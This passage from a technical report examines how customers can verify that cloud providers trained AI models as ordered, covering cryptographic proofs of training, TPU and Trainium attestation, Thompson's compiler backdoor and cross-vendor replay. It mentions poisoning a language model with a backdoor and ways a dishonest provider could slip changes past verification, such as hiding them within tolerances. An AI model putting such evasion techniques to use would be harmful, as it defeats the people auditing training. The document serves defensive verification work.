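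The smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of a 1,000-step segment, or about 25 million tokens. That is roughly sixty times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that gave a 13-billion-weight model a backdoor. A cloud customer can use the memory test to check, with little computation, that the provider didn't skip the data it was paid to train on, but the customer has to replay the steps to look for added data.

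## Cryptographic proofs of training

Replaying a sample of training steps can miss a single altered step, while replaying every step means paying for the training twice. With a cryptographic proof, the provider does extra work to produce a short file that the customer can check in seconds without repeating any training. Kalai (2025), in *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems*, motivates such proofs by asking how a cloud customer can know that an untrusted platform did the requested computation.

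### What a proof guarantees

In cryptographers' terms, the provider is the prover and the customer is the verifier. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, require four properties of a proof:

- Completeness: an honest provider with a true claim can produce a proof that passes.
- Soundness: a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the customer learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.
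- Succinctness: the size of the proof and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

Soundness usually depends on the assumption that the provider can't solve certain hard mathematical problems. The customer doesn't have to trust a chipmaker, as attestation requires, or choose a tolerance, as inexact replay requires.

A proof system's soundness covers only the claim that the software encodes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model produced a particular output. That version did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a proof could still pass after someone had altered the weights.

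### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the arithmetic in a training step consists of matrix products, C = AB. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Once the provider has committed to C, the customer picks a random vector r, such as (1, 9), and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

Here Br is (59, 79), and both sides come to (217, 493). If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, the right side would be (217, 502). This test, Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 50 million multiplications for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, compared with 69 billion for recomputing C.

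The sumcheck protocol saves the customer even more work. Each entry of C is a sum, such as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The line a(x) = 1 + x has the values 1 and 2 at x = 0 and x = 1, and the line b(x) = 5 + 2x has the values 5 and 7. Multiplying them gives

g(x) = a(x) · b(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x²

and g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19, the entry of C.

The provider sends g, and the customer checks that g(0) + g(1) is 19. The customer then picks a random x, such as 10, and checks that g(10) equals a(10) · b(10), which it does, since both are 275. A provider that claimed 20 instead of 19 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 8x + 2x², which gives 285 at x = 10 and fails the second check. Two different polynomials of degree two or less agree at two points at most. Real systems pick x from a range of about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing.

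Each doubling of the sum's length adds one round. The provider sends three numbers per round, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds and 36 numbers (ZKProof, 2020). At the end, the customer needs only the value of each matrix's polynomial at a random point. The provider supplies these values and shows that they match commitments it made earlier. The customer can check all of C at once by applying the test to a random combination of its entries.

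For exponentials and similar functions, which don't fit this pattern, the provider proves that every input-output pair appears in a table both sides agreed on beforehand.

### Two claims called "proof of training"

Researchers use "proof of training" for two different claims. One is that the provider carried out every training step as declared, on the declared data. The other is that a finished model reaches a certain score.

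zkLLMPoT, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, lets a trainer prove how a model scores on an auditor's test. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a certain kind of text, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor picks the test texts only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.

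For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes 138 to 206 seconds more, but the trainer does this once per model. The proving times are sums of separate timings for individual operations on synthetic inputs, so they don't show how long a complete proof would take.

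The amount of computation the proof requires doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof leaves out the gradients, the optimizer and the training data. Liang and colleagues state that they do not verify the training process. A model that was trained on the wrong data or has a backdoor could pass.

A customer who has the weights can measure the score directly, so the proof is more useful to customers of fine-tuning services that keep the weights secret. It could show them whether the hidden model has learned anything. Liang and colleagues cite a published case in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference large enough for their method to show.

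### The cost of proving every step

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves the training itself. After each step, Kaizen produces a proof that also covers all the earlier steps, so the final proof stays about the same size however long the run is. It was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. The first version took 22 minutes to prove one step. Liang and colleagues give about 15 minutes for the published version, with 130 milliseconds to check the proof. At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days, and VGG-11 is only about one eight-hundredth the size of an 8-billion-weight language model.

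Other designs can be faster. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a system called zkDL proved the forward and backward passes of a network of similar size within tens of seconds.

For large language models, researchers have started with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves the forward pass, the gradients and the weight update. On one A100, proving one training step on one example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking took less than 4 seconds.

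For a 7-billion-weight model, these figures imply about six to eight minutes per example. The earlier fine-tuning job had 20,000 examples, so proving all of it would take one GPU roughly three months or more, although several GPUs could share the work.

The VeriLoRA paper puts the proving time at about a thousand times that of the step itself. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the VeriLoRA paper, measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for the 7-billion-weight model. Their highest ratio implies that an ordinary step on 2,048 tokens took about 23 milliseconds, but an A100 would need at least 180 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for a whole model of this size. Their comparison therefore probably covers only part of the model, and the ratio is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

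In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report only 17 to 31 seconds per step, with one final certificate for the whole run. This figure is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported.

### Why proving is so slow

GPUs are fast at training partly because their matrix units multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Xia and colleagues explain that proof systems often use whole numbers about 256 bits long, and a GPU needs many small operations to multiply two of them. Until very recently, proof software did not use the matrix units.

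The provider must also account for every intermediate value in the step, including activations, gradients and table lookups. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-weight model, this requires about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

Committing to all this data takes a long time too. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients, and proving its value at a point, took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Larger jobs may not fit in memory. In Xia and colleagues' own tests, a LoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

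Speeding up one part of the proving process has a smaller effect on the total time, because another part then becomes the bottleneck. One GPU design ran the sumcheck about eight times as fast but completed the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast. When Xia and colleagues made four improvements to zkLLM's software, some steps got faster and others slower, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

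They see more promise in reusing commitments to weights that never change. This suits LoRA, which keeps the base model's weights fixed, but full training changes the weights at every step, so the provider would need new commitments each time.

### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, while chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only two significant digits. The matrix C from the earlier example is still correct, because all its entries have two digits. But in the second row of Freivalds' test, the chip gets 180 + 320 = 500 on one side and 43 + 450 = 493, which it rounds to 490, on the other, so the customer would reject a correct result.

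Most existing systems avoid this by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, whole numbers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.935 from the one-weight model becomes 935, but with a scale of 100 it becomes 93.5, which the system has to round to 93 or 94. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, call this conversion an awkward indirection, because the provider proves that it exactly carried out a computation that only approximates the intended one.

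If the provider also trains in fixed-point numbers, the proof applies to the delivered model, but the model may be slightly worse. Akgül and colleagues found that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. If the provider instead trains in floating point and proves a separate fixed-point run, the two runs will diverge, and the proof won't apply to the weights the customer receives.

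Xia and colleagues suggest training models in integer formats from the start, so that the GPU's results can go directly into the proof. OPEN-1B, the model trained to repeat exactly on different hardware, already used 8-bit integers for most of its matrix multiplication, which raised its final loss. Nobody knows yet how well such formats would preserve the quality of larger models.

Bitan and colleagues keep the rounding but change the sumcheck protocol so that the customer accepts each round if the two sides agree within a margin. A dishonest provider can exploit the margin to shrink a large error a little in every round, so the analysis has to limit the total reduction over all rounds. For ordinary real numbers, the error that the customer can miss may grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The work is still theoretical, and, as with inexact replay, a provider could hide a small change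 within the margin.

### Committing to every step and proving a sample

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a third approach, which proves the floating-point arithmetic itself, including rounding, but only for a sample of the results. They designed it for governments that want to check developers' claims about very large training runs.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step and add the hashes to a chain. An auditor later picks a step and some random positions in its arrays. The developer reruns the step, which must produce exactly the same results, and supplies the numbers at those positions. The developer then proves that the numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

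The proof treats each floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, and checks these parts against the rounding rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations a proof must satisfy.

A developer could still publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. To prevent this, a device on the network hashes the data that passes between machines, and the auditor checks that the developer's hashes agree. Ideally, the device is a physical tap that the auditor owns. A network card with attested firmware would be easier to install, but the auditor would have to trust its maker. Neither device can capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. A cloud customer needs the tap less, because it mainly wants to know whether the delivered weights follow from the ordered steps. The customer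 would also need the provider's permission to install one.

The main estimates are a 2–10% slowdown in training and a usable prototype within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. Only some of the figures used to make these estimates were measured.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exact repetition | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing, current software | 1.6–3.3% | Measured |
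| Slowdown from hashing, improved software | 0.5–1.5% | Projected |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Total slowdown for Llama 3.1 405B | 2–10% | Projected |
| Time to a usable prototype | 36 months | Projected |

With the measured cost of hashing instead of the projected one, the total would be 3.2–11.5%, still a modest price.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their estimate of 2–10% with an earlier one by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times. The comparison is misleading because the 2–10% covers only the slowdown in training and leaves out the work of making the proofs. Most of the reduction in that work comes from proving fewer outputs. For one large matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, the developer would prove 4,605 of about 33.5 million outputs, or one in 7,300.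 Handling floating-point numbers directly, instead of through general-purpose proof software, reduces the work by a further factor of about 11.

If at least 1% of the outputs are wrong, a sample of 4,605 is virtually certain to include at least one of them. If only one output is wrong, the chance of sampling it is about 1 in 7,300, and that assumes the auditor picked the step containing it. Like random replay, the method is therefore unlikely to catch a provider that changes very little.

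Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even a sampled proof of one step requires 26 trillion constraints. They assume that a GPU can prove about a million constraints per second, so the proof would take roughly 7,200 GPU-hours. They estimate that a training run of this size takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so each proved step would add around 0.07%. Proving 1,000 steps would add about 70%. They expect all the proofs together to take a fraction of a percent of the training budget, which is enough for only a few complete steps.

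The riskiest part of the plan is the backward pass, which computes the gradients. No one has yet proved it for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The protocol also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

Faulty chips also make verification difficult, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size. If the auditor picked a step with such an error, an honest developer's rerun wouldn't match the published hashes. A developer could also blame deliberate changes on faulty hardware.

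### Does the customer need zero knowledge?

A cloud customer who supplied the code, data and starting weights already knows everything a zero-knowledge proof would hide. The customer needs a proof that is sound, and succinct so that checking it takes little computation.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" (zero-knowledge) for proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge. According to ZKProof, the basic sumcheck protocol is not zero-knowledge either, so designers have to add commitments that hide the data.

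Leaving out zero knowledge would probably not make proofs of training practical. Allen and colleagues write that stronger privacy typically adds to the prover's workload, especially if the proof also has to hide the model's structure. But the main sources of overhead that Xia and colleagues identify are long numbers, huge quantities of intermediate values and the commitments to them, and most of this overhead would remain.

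A customer with the code and data can also replay the steps. Replaying a step takes about as much computation as running it once, while a VeriLoRA proof takes around a thousand times as much. Even Verde, in which several providers repeat the whole job and a referee settles any disagreement, takes less than ten times the computation of an ordinary run. With a proof, the customer needs neither matching chips nor a second provider, and can pass the proof on to others. For most cloud customers, though, these advantages wouldn't justify the extra computation.

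Zero-knowledge proofs are useful when one side wants to keep information secret. A developer might want to show a regulator how it trained a model without revealing the data, or a fine-tuning service might want to keep its weights private. A customer of such a service can't replay the training, and for now has to choose between a proof that takes a great deal of computation and a check inside the provider's own TEE, as in AFTUNE.

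## Can TPUs and other proprietary accelerators be audited?

Cryptographic proofs of training are not yet practical, so customers have to rely on attestation or replay, and it matters who made the accelerator. Most of the evidence about both methods comes from NVIDIA GPUs. When a customer rents a TPU from Google or a Trainium chip from Amazon, the same company designed the chip, wrote much of its software and usually runs the data center.

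Whether such a chip can be audited may mean any of these:

- Can outsiders inspect the design of the chip and its firmware?
- Can the chip prove its identity and the state it is in?
- Can the customer check its results without trusting it?

The answers can differ for the same chip. NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, have a largely closed design but can attest to their state.

### What outsiders can see of a TPU

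Google describes its TPUs in talks and papers. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), for instance, presents the seventh generation with a block diagram of its matrix units, memory and network links. A programmer can learn a good deal from this, but it doesn't show the circuits in enough detail for an outsider to check them for hidden functions. Google keeps the circuit design and the firmware private.

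The TPU compiler is partly open. Anyone can read the parts of XLA that simplify and rearrange a program, but Google distributes the part that produces TPU instructions as a compiled library, libtpu. A customer who suspects a compiler bug can send Google a small program that fails, but depends on Google to find the cause.

Outside reviewers have seen more than customers can. NCC Group (2025), the consultancy that examined Confidential Space, also reviewed Private AI Compute, a service in which Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs for phone users. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the public report. They covered the TPU platform but not the AMD-based machines that run other parts of the service. Google commissioned the work and a customer can't repeat it, but it is still better evidence than Google's claims alone, at least about the system as it stood in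 2025.

### What older TPUs can prove

Google's servers contain a security chip called Titan, which checks the software a machine starts. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) says the chip is meant to let Google "securely identify and measure" its platforms. This helps Google notice a tampered server, but it doesn't by itself give customers anything to check.

Ironwood has a root of trust on the TPU itself, which supports secure boot and controls access for testing and debugging. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy also list hardware support for Component Measurement and Authentication, a standard way for a host processor to request a plug-in device's certificate and signed measurements. So the chip has the hardware for attestation. Customers could use it only if Google also passed on the signed responses and published the certificates and the expected measurements.

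Google already uses attested TPUs for its own service. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform", available since the sixth generation, Trillium, on which nobody can open a command line. Servers check each other's attestation before exchanging data, and a server gets its credentials only if its measurements match Google's internal reference values. The attestation relies on keys in Titan, and a Google service verifies it. Google publishes hashes of the application programs, and in 2025 it planned to let outside experts also inspect the attestation evidence.

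This arrangement protects people who send questions to a finished model against an intruder or a rogue administrator, but it offers them much less protection against Google, which could change the list of acceptable software. Developers who rent TPUs for training get no equivalent. According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers can't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

### The TPU 8tx

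On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system intended to change this. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) describes it as one of two additions to the eighth generation of TPUs. It uses the same accelerator silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's chip for large-scale training, but its host processors are AMD's fifth-generation EPYC instead of Google's own Axion. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes the 8tx as the first cloud TPU with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

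AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) isolates the virtual machine on the host. The system then checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, as TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports. A check built into the hardware could make it harder to borrow a report from another accelerator, as Chuang and colleagues did with an NVIDIA GPU, but whether it would depends on details Google hasn't released.

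EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports AMD's claim that the design can protect prompts, weights and intermediate data, both in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU. AMD describes the data as isolated rather than encrypted while the TPU processes it. That isn't unusual, since NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs also leave the memory inside the chip package unencrypted.

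AMD mentions inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as uses of the 8tx, while Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents it as a system for "secure and confidential inference". Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists small-scale training as a second use. Large-scale pretraining still runs on the 8t, for which Google has announced no confidential version. A customer could perhaps fine-tune a model on attested TPUs, but would have to pretrain it on unattested ones.

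Google claims almost no loss of speed. Like NVIDIA's similar claim for its GPUs, this is best read as applying to inference until somebody measures training on the 8tx.

TechRadar notes that key security details are unpublished. Before relying on the machine, a customer would need to know:

- who signs the TPU's report, and whether anyone outside Google can verify it
- which firmware measurements to expect
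- whether the links between TPUs are encrypted
- how many TPUs one protected virtual machine can use
- which version of SEV protects the host

The version of SEV affects who vouches for the machine. Plain SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory. SEV-SNP also protects that memory from changes by the host, and it gives the virtual machine a report signed with a key that AMD certifies. On Google Cloud, a virtual machine with plain SEV gets its attestation from a virtual security chip that Google runs. Google's newest confidential GPU machine uses plain SEV, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*. The 8tx checks its accelerators in a way that resembles an AMD feature built on SEV-SNP, so it probably has the stronger version, but Google should confirm this.

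An AMD signature wouldn't be enough either. The hosts use AMD's Zen 5 design, and the Mior attack switched off SEV-SNP's protections on that design before AMD released its firmware fix. According to EconoTimes, the provider or the server's manufacturer also has to enable AMD's protections, so the customer needs a report showing that they are on.

Nobody could check these points on a real machine in November. Tom's Hardware listed the system as "coming soon", with no price or shipping date, and TechRadar found that, according to Google's documentation, confidential virtual machines still could not be used with TPUs.

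### Amazon's Nitro system and Trainium

Amazon has offered attestation for longer than Google has offered it for TPUs, but Amazon's protection comes from its own hardware and software rather than from a TEE in the processor. Its Nitro system moves storage, networking and management from the main processor to separate Amazon-designed cards and leaves only a small hypervisor on the host. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to this system or read a customer's memory.

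Amazon first offered attestation for Nitro Enclaves, small isolated virtual machines with no disk and no network connection of their own. An enclave can get a signed document from the hypervisor with hashes of its image, kernel and application. The customer can add a nonce and a public key, much as in the fine-tuning example. But an enclave can't use an accelerator, so it is suited to guarding keys or checking results rather than training a model.

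In 2025, Amazon extended attestation to whole virtual machines, including those with GPUs and Trainium chips. The customer builds a machine image and calculates its expected hashes. A virtual security chip, NitroTPM, then reports what the machine started, including the kernel, the Trainium driver and any training script built into the image. The report would show if an administrator had started the wrong image.

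Both kinds of document rely on Amazon's certificate authority. If the customer suspects Amazon, an Amazon signature on a statement about an Amazon machine adds little more than a promise that Amazon can't later deny having made. That promise has some legal weight, because Amazon's service terms include its commitment on staff access. Amazon also rents out machines with SEV-SNP, which produces reports signed with AMD's keys, but those machines don't have Trainium chips.

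In late 2022, Amazon hired the consultancy NCC Group to review the architecture of Nitro against a list of claims, mainly that Amazon employees can't access customers' data. NCC Group found no gap in the design that would undermine the claims. This supports the security of the design, but an architecture review can't show that a particular server was built to match it. The review also dealt with access to data rather than the accuracy of training.

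Customers have less evidence about Trainium itself. The NitroTPM document describes software on the host and is signed by Nitro, not by the accelerator. In 2024, Amazon said it planned to encrypt data on its way to the next generation of the chip, Trainium2. That would help with confidentiality, but to verify Trainium's firmware, a customer would still need a signed measurement of it and a reference value to compare it with. Amazon publishes the driver's source code, but much of the compiler comes as a compiled package, as with TPUs.

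### When another company signs

NVIDIA's firmware is about as closed as Google's, but its GPUs have an advantage because NVIDIA certifies their signing keys and usually doesn't own the data centre where they run. Google would need NVIDIA's help, a stolen key or an attack on the hardware to misrepresent an H100 in its own data centre, whereas it might need only its own signature to misrepresent a TPU.

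| Machine | Who can vouch for the host | Who can vouch for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, one confidential H100 | Intel | NVIDIA |
| Google Cloud, TPUs up to Ironwood | Google | Nobody outside Google |
| Google Cloud, TPU 8tx | Probably AMD | Not published |
| Amazon, Trainium | Amazon | Amazon, through Nitro |

One example of separate signers is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind its phones' AI features, which runs partly on Google's machines. Google Cloud lists the protections as Intel's TDX, NVIDIA's confidential computing and Google's Titan chips, so no single company supplies all the evidence.

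A chip vendor's independence depends partly on its financial ties to cloud providers, though. NVIDIA owns shares in CoreWeave, which rents out its GPUs, and sells chips to every large provider. Signing false reports for one of them would risk its whole business, so it has a strong reason not to, but it isn't disinterested. TEE.fail and DDRop also let a provider forge an Intel report without Intel's help.

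A separate company can also check the reports. Intel's Trust Authority, which NCC Group calls an independent verifier, does this for Confidential Space. For a TPU, such a verifier would still compare Google's signature with Google's reference values.

TechRadar reports that Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. If Google then publishes a way to verify them, it would be vouching for chips in another company's data centers, as NVIDIA does now with its GPUs. That would give Oracle's customers, but not Google's customers using the same chip, a signer independent of their cloud provider.

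### On-demand machines, reserved clusters and owned chips

How the customer obtains the chips also affects how much inspection is possible. The provider assigns an on-demand machine when the customer requests one, so the customer may get a different machine next week. The customer can inspect software inside the virtual machine, test the accelerator's arithmetic and repeat steps, but can't build up a history of particular chips. The customer can also check a run by renting on-demand machines for an hour in another region, under another account, and replaying steps there. An insider who controls the original servers may not control those machines.

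A reserved cluster stays with one customer for weeks or months, so the customer can test every chip before training, note which ones give odd results and measure how much honest replays differ on that hardware. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy list built-in self-tests and measures against silent data corruption among Ironwood's features, but the customer's own tests don't depend on Google's reports of those features. A reservation doesn't normally let the customer enter the building or read the firmware.

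Google Cloud customers can't reserve confidential H100 machines or, more generally, virtual machines with TDX, and they can't run TDX machines on servers set aside for one customer. They can reserve the confidential machine with an RTX PRO 6000. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists the H100s only as spot machines, which Google can take back at any time, or as flex-start machines, which start when capacity is free. A customer who wants attestation on an H100 therefore has to plan for interruptions and protect every checkpoint. For Ironwood TPUs, Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* lists several rental options as open only to customers on an approved list.

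NVIDIA's customers are no longer the only ones who can own or host their chips. Vahdat writes that Google now lets customers put TPUs in their own data centres, and that nearly 100 customers use TPUs in all. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to do this with the 8tx.

| Arrangement | What the customer can inspect | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Software in the virtual machine, results of test calculations | The history of the chip, the host, the building |
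| Reserved | The same, on known chips over a long period | The host and the building |
| In the customer's building | Access to the room, added devices, network cables, stored checkpoints | The accelerator's firmware and circuits |

A customer with TPUs in its own building decides who can touch the memory slots, which removes the easiest way to install an interposer. It can attach a network device that hashes the traffic between machines, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, and keep the chips to replay runs years later. It can't read or replace firmware that Google has signed. Its control also depends on who administers the machines. Amazon sells a service called AI Factories that puts Trainium chips and GPUs in a customer's data centre, but Amazon still operates them.

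For the 8tx, the building's owner may even be the party to guard against. TechRadar quotes Google's Mark Lohmeyer as saying the technology reduces the risk from people with physical access in third-party facilities. A company that places its weights on a machine in someone else's building wants that protection, but an owner training its own model mostly wants to see what the chip is doing.

### Open roots of trust

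Some of the closed parts could be opened. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a security chip, including its circuits and firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started in 2022, is a smaller design that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Caliptra as the component that gives a chip package a unique identity and provides attestation.

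Caliptra starts from a secret unique to each chip. When the chip starts, it combines the secret with a hash of the first firmware to derive a key,

K = F(secret, H(firmware))

where H is a hash function and F mixes the two inputs in a way that nobody can reverse. Altered firmware gets a different key, and a certificate that contains its own hash, so it can't pass for the original. With an open design, outsiders can check that the circuits really do this and contain no second way to obtain the key.

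Caliptra covers only a tiny part of an accelerator. The matrix units and their firmware remain as closed as before. Caliptra also records measurements that other parts of the chip send it, so a flaw in those parts can put false values into a correctly signed report. A manufacturer still has to certify each chip's identity, so even with an open design, attestation of Google's chips would depend on Google. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy don't name the design behind Ironwood's root of trust, so it may or may not be Caliptra.

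Reading the published circuit design also doesn't reveal whether the factory followed it. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested one way to check in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They photographed four real chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with design files they had altered in 40 places to imitate tampering. They found 37 of the 40 differences, and the three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, made on a 28-nanometre process. Today's accelerators have far smaller features. The method also destroys the chip and needs the full layout, which no customer has for a TPU.

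### Thompson's compiler

Software has long had the problem that a published design may not match what runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described a backdoor that no one could find by reading source code. He altered a C compiler so that it added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He then restored the clean source. Every later compiler built from that source with the altered compiler would contain the backdoor.

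Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-placed bug in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find. A TPU customer depends on several such levels, including the compiler and the firmware, either of which could recognise a particular training program and change one operation in it.

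David Wheeler published a partial answer, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. To check whether a suspect compiler, A, comes from source code S, the checker also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, contains different instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. Since X behaves as S specifies, the result, Y, should match A bit for bit.

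Y will differ from A if A contains a backdoor that isn't in S. T can contain backdoors too, as long as none affects the compilation of S in the same way as A's. Wheeler used Intel's compiler as T to check the open-source compiler GCC, and he also caught a compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

Wheeler's method needs the source code and a compiler that gives the same output every time. In one of his early tests, two bytes of junk that a compiler had left in its stored numbers caused a harmless mismatch. A match shows only that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source to find any backdoor written there. Google could apply the method to its TPU compiler, but customers can't, because they don't have all of the source.

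### Comparing runs across vendors

A customer can apply Wheeler's idea without Google's source code by running the same training steps on a TPU and on another company's chip, then comparing the resulting weights. To go undetected, a backdoor in the TPU or its compiler would need a counterpart in the other company's hardware or software that changed the weights in the same way. Like Wheeler's second compiler, the other chip doesn't have to be fully trustworthy, as long as its faults differ from the TPU's.

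Wheeler tested a compiler in order to trust its later output, but a replay checks the training steps themselves. It can therefore expose firmware that passed every test and then altered a step during the real run, provided the customer replays that step. Passing is only weak evidence about the next run, though, because a chip's behavior can change, unlike a compiled file.

The main obstacle is getting results that match exactly. Wheeler could compare files bit for bit, but no tested system gives identical training results on a TPU and a GPU. CertiSum's method might extend to TPUs, but Rhyner and colleagues didn't test it on one. Unless it does, the customer needs a tolerance, and would have to run honest training steps on both a TPU and a GPU to measure how much the results normally differ.

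Some differences come from settings. By default, the JAX framework rounds the inputs of 32-bit matrix products to 16 bits on a TPU. The weight 0.935 from the one-weight model would become about 0.9336, while a GPU replay in true 32-bit arithmetic would use 0.935. The customer should specify the precision explicitly for both. Trainium can round at random, turning 2.3 into 2 about 70% of the time and into 3 the rest. This can improve low-precision training, but for a replay the customer would have to turn it off or reproduce the chip's random numbers.

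Shared software also weakens the comparison. XLA compiles programs for both GPUs and TPUs, so a mistake in the shared part would affect both results in the same way. A replay through PyTorch's own GPU kernels would be more independent, but it would require rewriting the training code and probably setting a larger tolerance.

Replaying a sample of the training steps on GPUs is affordable. One pretraining step for a model with 8 billion weights on 4 million tokens takes an H100 about eight minutes at 400 trillion operations per second. Replaying 1% of a 100,000-step run would take roughly 130 GPU-hours, and the customer would also have to pay to move the checkpoints from Google to another provider. If a replayed step doesn't match the original, the customer can't tell from those two machines alone which was wrong. The customer would first repeat the step on a different TPU, which would expose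 a defective chip, and then on a third company's hardware or a CPU. If all the TPUs matched one another but none of the other chips matched them, the likely causes would be the TPU compiler, the firmware or a badly chosen tolerance, and only Google could inspect the first two.

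## Whether safety-critical training should rely on rented machines

A developer could avoid some of this checking by training only on machines it owns. That may be a reason to own the machines used for safety-critical training, where people will rely on the result to judge or limit an AI system's risks. However, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading laboratories, train their models on machines that other companies run.

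### Where the leading laboratories train

Anthropic (2026) says it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, with Amazon as its main training partner. Later in April 2026, it committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. It was then using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

The list of suppliers has since grown. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing names Microsoft as a third main cloud supplier and discloses deals worth up to $120.5 billion to use NVIDIA GPUs owned by SpaceX. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to particular chips and clouds.

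OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which runs on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a Stargate site in Texas. This is probably the same site. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists ten companies that supply its computing power, chips or data centres, including Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave.

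Google, by contrast, trains its Gemini models on TPUs it designs itself. According to Vahdat, it also supplies TPUs to other frontier laboratories, so some of its customers are its competitors.

### The argument for checking or avoiding rented machines

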